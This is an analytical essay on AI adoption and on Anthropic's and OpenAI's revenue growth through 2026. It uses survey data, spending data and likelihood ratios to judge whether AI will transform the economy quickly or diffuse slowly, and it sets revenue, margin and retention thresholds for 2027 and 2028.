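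According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June and weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world output. About 36%, or some 620 people, worked at organisations with more than $1 billion of revenue, which is enough to make a rise of 13 percentage points meaningful. The profit question is less informative, because respondents were judging their own employers, and someone whose employer's gain rose from 1% of profit to 10% would answer "yes" both times.

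Low spending also makes any effect on profit hard to detect. If the median firm earned back five times the $196 it spends per employee, the gain would be about $1,000 per employee a year, which could easily be hidden by ordinary changes in sales and wages. The flat 37% is more troubling for companies that spend heavily.

Another consulting firm, Bain, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Consulting firms sell help with AI projects, so they benefit when companies believe they are handling those projects badly. But Jean-Marc Chanoine, chief sales officer at the software company Templafy, also told IT Brew that many businesses overran their budgets and then struggled to explain what they had gained.

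Evidence from programming doesn't depend on managers' opinions. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Their research is probably the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which releases rose by only 30%.

The missing downloads suggest that even the extra releases overstate what users gained. But people have limited time to try new software, so a program can be useful to its author and still attract few downloads. Companies also write a lot of code only for their own use. Public software is therefore an incomplete test of what Anthropic's corporate customers get.

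Ramp's data also suggest that customers are buying tools for their staff more than replacements for them. If agents worked around the clock without direction, about 14% of token use would fall on Sundays. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The weekly pattern is better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, since an agent that a programmer launches on Tuesday morning might work alone until the evening.

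Supporters of either view can reply that benefits arrive after the spending. A company might spend two years paying for AI, retraining staff and redesigning its procedures before it earns anything back, as factory owners did with electricity. Until then, its managers would truthfully tell McKinsey that AI hadn't raised profits. Coding agents took off only about half a year before the 2026 survey, so many companies had barely begun. There are also isolated reports of large gains. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, though PwC also sells work based on Claude.

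The companies that spend the most have kept paying. In Ramp's revised figures, spending per employee in the top 1% fell about 13% from July to August, then rose to a new high in October. Firms with such large bills have a strong reason to check whether the spending is worth it, although a start-up may also keep spending because its rivals do and its investors expect it to.

A delay could explain weak results for a few years, but it could also become an excuse for a product that never pays off. If a delay is the reason, companies that adopted agents early should report higher profits before the others do. McKinsey could test this in 2027 by asking companies how much their profits have changed and comparing those that were already scaling agents in 2025 or 2026 with those that started later.

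## How much several-fold growth should shift belief

Evidence about customers' profits may take years to arrive, but new revenue figures appear every few months. You and Bye think even one more quarter of very fast growth would be important evidence about AI's path, though they don't say how much it should shift anyone's beliefs. Calculating that shift requires a likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood ratio

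A likelihood ratio compares how probable two views made the same observation:

likelihood ratio = probability if the fast-transformation view is right ÷ probability if the slow-diffusion view is right

Evidence favours one view over another only to the extent that the first view made it more probable. Readers multiply the odds they started with by the ratio of the probabilities the two views gave the evidence. If both views gave tripled revenue the same probability, the ratio is 1, and a tripling shouldn't change anyone's mind, however surprising it was.

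Suppose a reader thinks slow diffusion is four times as likely as fast transformation. The odds on fast transformation are then 1 to 4, or a 20% chance if one of the two views must be right. Suppose also that revenue has a 0.6 probability of tripling in 2027 if the fast view is right and 0.15 if the slow view is right. If revenue does triple, the odds on fast transformation are multiplied by 0.6 / 0.15 = 4 and become even. These probabilities, like the others in this section, are illustrative.

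A supporter of slow diffusion may object that 0.15 is too low. Coding agents started a new S-curve in late 2025, and agents for other office work could start another. If the probability of a tripling under the slow view is 0.3, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and the odds become 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

Choosing between 0.15 and 0.3 is hard. Epoch AI searched company history and found no company that had tripled its revenue in a year from above $10 billion, which favours 0.15. But the two AI companies' combined revenue has at least tripled three years running. This favours 0.3, because anyone who thinks it happened without a transformation under way should be less surprised if it happens a fourth time.

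If revenue fails to triple, the reader should become less confident in the fast view. With a 0.15 probability of tripling on the slow view, a failure to triple has a probability of 0.85 on that view and 0.4 on the fast one, so the odds of the fast view fall to about 1 to 8.5 and its probability falls from 20% to about 11%. Before the year begins, the expected change in belief is zero. The reader should expect a tripling with probability 0.24 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15), and a 24% chance of rising to 50% balances a 76% chance of falling to about 11%.

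A second tripling in a row would be weaker evidence for the fast view than the first. A tripling in 2027 would rule out versions of the slow view in which AI revenue has a low ceiling, and the remaining versions would make another tripling more likely. If the probability of a second tripling after the first were 0.8 on the fast view and 0.4 on the slow one, the second ratio would be 2. The two years together would then give a ratio of 4 × 2 = 8, rather than 4 × 4 = 16, and odds of 2 to 1. For the same reason, readers whose starting odds already take account of the growth up to 2026 shouldn't count that growth again.

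Annual revenue and run rate can grow by different multiples, so it also matters which one triples. OpenAI expects its annual revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report from The Information. If OpenAI starts 2027 at a run rate of $50 billion and grows smoothly, its run rate would have to rise 3.8x, to about $190 billion, to reach that total. Anthropic grew so much during 2026 that its 2027 revenue would be about 2.5 times its 2026 revenue even if its run rate only doubled in 2027.

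The year-end run rate is therefore the better measure of growth during 2027. If Anthropic ends 2026 near $94 billion and OpenAI at $50 billion, the combined run rate will start 2027 at about $145 billion, and tripling would take it to about $430 billion. OpenAI's plan is weak evidence that the run rate will triple. The company has reason to set ambitious targets under either view, and in November it was nearly 20% behind its outlook for the quarter.

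### Why size matters

A tripling from $1 trillion would be stronger evidence that AI will transform the economy quickly than a tripling from $100 billion, because fewer versions of the slow view are compatible with it. On an S-curve that starts out growing 5x a year, revenue R with a ceiling of K becomes K / (1 + (K/R − 1)/5) after one year. This is at least 3R only if K is at least 6R. Tripling in a year therefore requires a ceiling of at least $600 billion when revenue starts at $100 billion, and at least $6 trillion when it starts at $1 trillion.

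Using rough assumptions about modest productivity gains, Epoch AI estimated revenue of between $220 billion and $2 trillion. Someone who expects slow diffusion can therefore easily accept a ceiling of $600 billion but would struggle to explain one of $6 trillion. For the slow view, the next table assumes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three ceilings, and a 50% chance that growth is otherwise fast enough. The probabilities for the fast view also fall as the amounts get larger, because a shortage of compute could stop revenue from tripling at $1 trillion even if the AI were good enough.

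| Combined revenue triples from | Ceiling needed | Probability, fast view | Probability, slow view | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast transformation, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $600 billion | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2 | 33% |
| $300 billion | $1.8 trillion | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 45% |
| $1 trillion | $6 trillion | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |

Each row includes the growth needed to reach its starting point, so the ratios shouldn't be multiplied together. To triple from $1 trillion, the two companies would have to add $2 trillion of sales in a year, more than four times Alphabet's annual revenue.

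### How revenue can mislead

Alphabet takes in about $471 billion a year, mostly from advertising, and has not automated most cognitive work. An AI company could also reach that size without doing so, by selling a very popular tool. OpenAI's advertising sales are now only about 6% of its run rate. If they grew to $50 billion a year and everything else stayed the same, OpenAI's revenue would nearly double without its models doing any more of its customers' work.

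Falling prices have the opposite effect, because they let customers use far more AI without paying more. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites a Morningstar estimate that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A customer who still needed only that level of performance would have to process 34 times as much text to spend the same amount. Many customers instead move to better and more expensive models, which is partly why revenue has risen.

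Customers can also use models that earn OpenAI and Anthropic nothing. Vercel, a platform for software developers, sends requests to many companies' models. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, handled 13% of the text on the platform in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. If work keeps moving to open models, AI could spread quickly through the economy while the two companies' sales stall.

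Revenue might also fail to reflect the change that matters most to the fast-transformation view, which is AI companies automating their own research. A company wouldn't sell that research, so its sales would benefit only when it released better models. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that helps build the next AI the core of its business plan. If Anthropic moved a fifth of the chips that serve customers to research, its sales would fall by about a fifth at unchanged prices and efficiency, even as its research sped up.

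Supporters of the fast view can attribute weak sales to companies saving AI for research only if they have separate evidence that research has accelerated, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic. Otherwise, rising sales would count as evidence that AI is useful and falling sales as evidence that companies are saving it for research. Both views would then fit any sales figures equally well, and revenue would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

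### Revenue compared with pay

Comparing AI revenue with the cost of the people who do similar work gives a better sense of scale than comparing it with other companies' revenue. If the United States has two million software engineers and each costs an employer $180,000 a year, the total is $360 billion a year. Both inputs are round assumptions, not official statistics.

The closest comparisons for all office work are the $40 trillion that Anthropic's prospectus gives for knowledge work and the $22 trillion that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for work people can do remotely. Both figures include profits as well as pay, so AI revenue would be a larger share of pay alone.

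| Combined run rate | Compared with assumed US software pay | Share of the value of remote work | Share of the value of knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $131 billion (October 2026) | 36% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| $430 billion | 119% | 2% | 1.1% |
| $1.3 trillion | 3.6 times | 6% | 3.3% |
| $3 trillion | 8.3 times | 14% | 7.5% |

Most of the two companies' revenue doesn't come from American programming, so the first comparison overstates how much of that work AI has taken on. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from coding and two-thirds of that came from the United States, its American coding revenue would be about $27 billion a year, or 7.5% of the assumed wage bill. Revenue from OpenAI's Codex would add to this.

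Even the 7.5% doesn't measure how much of the work AI does. If AI wrote code for a tenth of what people charge, $27 billion would buy code that people would have charged $270 billion to write, three-quarters of the wage bill. But the number of American software engineers was still growing in the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Much of the AI-written code must therefore be code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

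Under these assumptions, one more tripling would bring the two companies' revenue above what American employers spend on software engineers. Coding could still supply much of that revenue if AI companies sold heavily abroad or customers wanted far more software. Otherwise, most of the new revenue would have to come from other kinds of work, so the share from outside coding is worth watching.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

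Growth slowed sharply after July 2026, which gives an early chance to use this method, though the latest figures are incomplete. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Anthropic had published no figure for November when Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) traced a widely repeated $89.1 billion to a forecast by Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. Pu assumed 10% growth during the month. He also expects Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue to be $21.8 billion, 28% more than in the third quarter.

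If Pu is right about November, the combined run rate rose from about $105 billion in the summer to $139 billion at the end of that month. That would be a pace of about 2.3x a year, down from 7.5x earlier in 2026.

Quarterly revenue shows a similar pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose by nearly $8 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third. If Anthropic brings in $21.8 billion in the fourth quarter and OpenAI stays at its $50 billion run rate, the rise will be about $7.3 billion. On a single S-curve, revenue grows by the most dollars when it reaches half its ceiling, so a peak in the third quarter would imply a ceiling of only about $200 billion a year.

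That would strongly favor the slow-diffusion view, but the result depends heavily on two months in which OpenAI's run rate was flat. If the run rate had instead risen steadily to OpenAI's internal outlook of about $60 billion, the combined increase would have been about as large as in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' sources blame much of the shortfall on the weak debut of one model, GPT-6.2.

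Competition explains much of the change in each company's growth. OpenAI's growth accelerated in the third quarter while Anthropic's slowed, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. In October, OpenAI's growth stalled and Anthropic's run rate rose 14%. The timing fits customers moving to whichever company had the better recent model. But these moves don't change the two companies' combined revenue, so competition could slow its growth only if customers went elsewhere or prices fell.

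OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by a factor of five in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A company that can't serve all its customers would normally keep prices up, so a shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the whole slowdown. Anthropic was short of capacity, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term compute. The shortage probably held back some of Anthropic's sales, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's customers spent less than the company expected.

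There is stronger evidence for saturation, in which the most enthusiastic customers already use as much AI as they want. Meta and Microsoft pushed their staff towards in-house tools, and many other companies limited their engineers' spending. Businesses on Ramp bought many more tokens in October than in September but spent barely more, so budgets may have levelled off before demand for AI did. If so, growth could resume when managers see results that justify a larger budget, but it would depend more on customers' decisions than on models' test scores.

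Anthropic's main safety delay came too late to explain its autumn revenue growth. On 30 November the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article on its shares. The effect will come in 2027. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's later revenue back by six weeks, and revenue was growing 3x a year, it would be about 12% lower at any given date. Investors didn't seem worried, since the shares rose 16% that day, though other news also helped, including speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

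Dario Amodei has called for a law that would make AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successor. Anthropic has reportedly promised to wait 14 days. Such a law would slow automated research while allowing sales to continue, so revenue could stay high even if the economic transformation that the fast view expects came later.

Inconsistent figures can make growth appear to slow when it hasn't. Someone who compared the nearly $70 billion that Mills reported for OpenAI in late September with the $50 billion figure from November would conclude that the company's revenue had fallen almost 30% in two months.

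The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are very weak evidence about its future growth. Hindustan Times quotes the company's statement that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate", and Ehsan reports a warning that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to list such risks. Anthropic would probably have included much the same warnings whether it expected to grow 10x a year or 1.5x, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

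The slowdown slightly favours the slow view. Suppose four months at a pace between 2x and 3x had a probability of 0.6 on the slow view and 0.4 on the fast one, where the 0.4 allows for weak models, price cuts and scarce compute. July odds of 1 to 4 for fast transformation would then become 1 to 6 by the end of November, lowering its probability from 20% to 14%. A reader who thought such a slowdown was very unlikely on the fast view would lower that probability further.

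Even after the slowdown, few people expected the year's growth to fall far below 10x. thezvi quotes someone who had bet against Anthropic's run rate growing tenfold in 2026. The bettor had thought his money was lost, but after the third-quarter results he gave himself about a 30% chance of winning. He loses if Anthropic's run rate reaches about $90 billion at the end of December.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

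The table below lists results that would help separate the fast and slow views. Its thresholds and strengths are this report's judgement. For combined revenue, each strength is the ratio of a revenue range's probabilities under the two views. For the end of 2027, the four ranges, from highest to lowest, are assigned probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% on the fast view and 2%, 18%, 45% and 35% on the slow view. For the end of 2028, the probabilities are 20%, 30%, 38% and 12% on the fast view and 1%, 9%, 45% and 45% on the slow view. The 2028 ratios cover both years, so they replace the 2027 ratios and shouldn't be multiplied by them.

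A combined run rate somewhat above $1.3 trillion at the end of 2028 would favour the fast view but leave plenty of room for doubt. Both views allow that result, but it is less likely on the slow view, which requires a very high ceiling and almost no interruption to growth. The fast view requires only about 3x growth a year.

Margins are mainly useful for judging how much weight to give the revenue, because ordinary software businesses can also be very profitable. OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Including Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, the two companies' combined margin was about −31%, though they may adjust their results differently.

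At its third-quarter costs, OpenAI would have to more than double its prices to break even, even if it kept every customer. With a price elasticity of 2, an increase that large would cut its revenue by more than half. CNA reports that the company is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, far more than it reportedly expected in 2025, and another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI reaches $105 billion of revenue in 2027, its cash losses would fall from about 130% of revenue to 38%. Its growth would then be much better evidence of what customers will pay for.

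Neither company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from outside coding. A higher share would mean little if it rose only because coding sales fell, so in the table it counts in favour of fast transformation only when total revenue has also tripled. Advertising revenue shouldn't count towards the share.

Retention is informative partly because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The thresholds compare customers' December spending with what the same customers spent a year earlier, because twelve-month totals would still reflect the surge of early 2026.

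These results overlap, because if existing customers spend three times as much, combined revenue will probably have tripled too. Multiplying the ratios for retention and revenue would therefore count some of the same evidence twice. A long government pause would make low revenue less informative.

| Measure | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | View favoured | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate | over $700 billion | over $3 trillion | Fast transformation | Strongly: 10 to 1 in 2027, 20 to 1 in 2028 |
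| Combined run rate | $430–700 billion | $1.3–3 trillion | Fast transformation | Moderately: about 2 to 1, then 3 to 1 |
| Combined run rate | $250–430 billion | $500 billion–1.3 trillion | Slow diffusion | Barely: 1.5 to 1, then 1.2 to 1 |
| Combined run rate | under $250 billion | under $500 billion | Slow diffusion | Moderately: 3.5 to 1, then about 4 to 1 |
| Combined adjusted operating margin | above 0%, with revenue tripled | above 20%, with revenue tripled twice | Fast transformation | Weakly: 1.2 to 1 |
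| Combined adjusted operating margin | below −30% | below −15% | Neither | Makes any revenue growth count for about half as much |
| Share of revenue from outside coding | over 60%, with revenue tripled | over 75%, with revenue tripled twice | Fast transformation | Moderately: 2 to 1 |
| Share of revenue from outside coding | under 40% | under 40% | Slow diffusion | Weakly: 1.5 to 1 |
| Anthropic's net revenue retention | over 300% | over 250% | Fast transformation | Weakly: 1.5 to 1 |
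| Anthropic's net revenue retention | under 120% | under 110% | Slow diffusion | Moderately: 2 to 1 |
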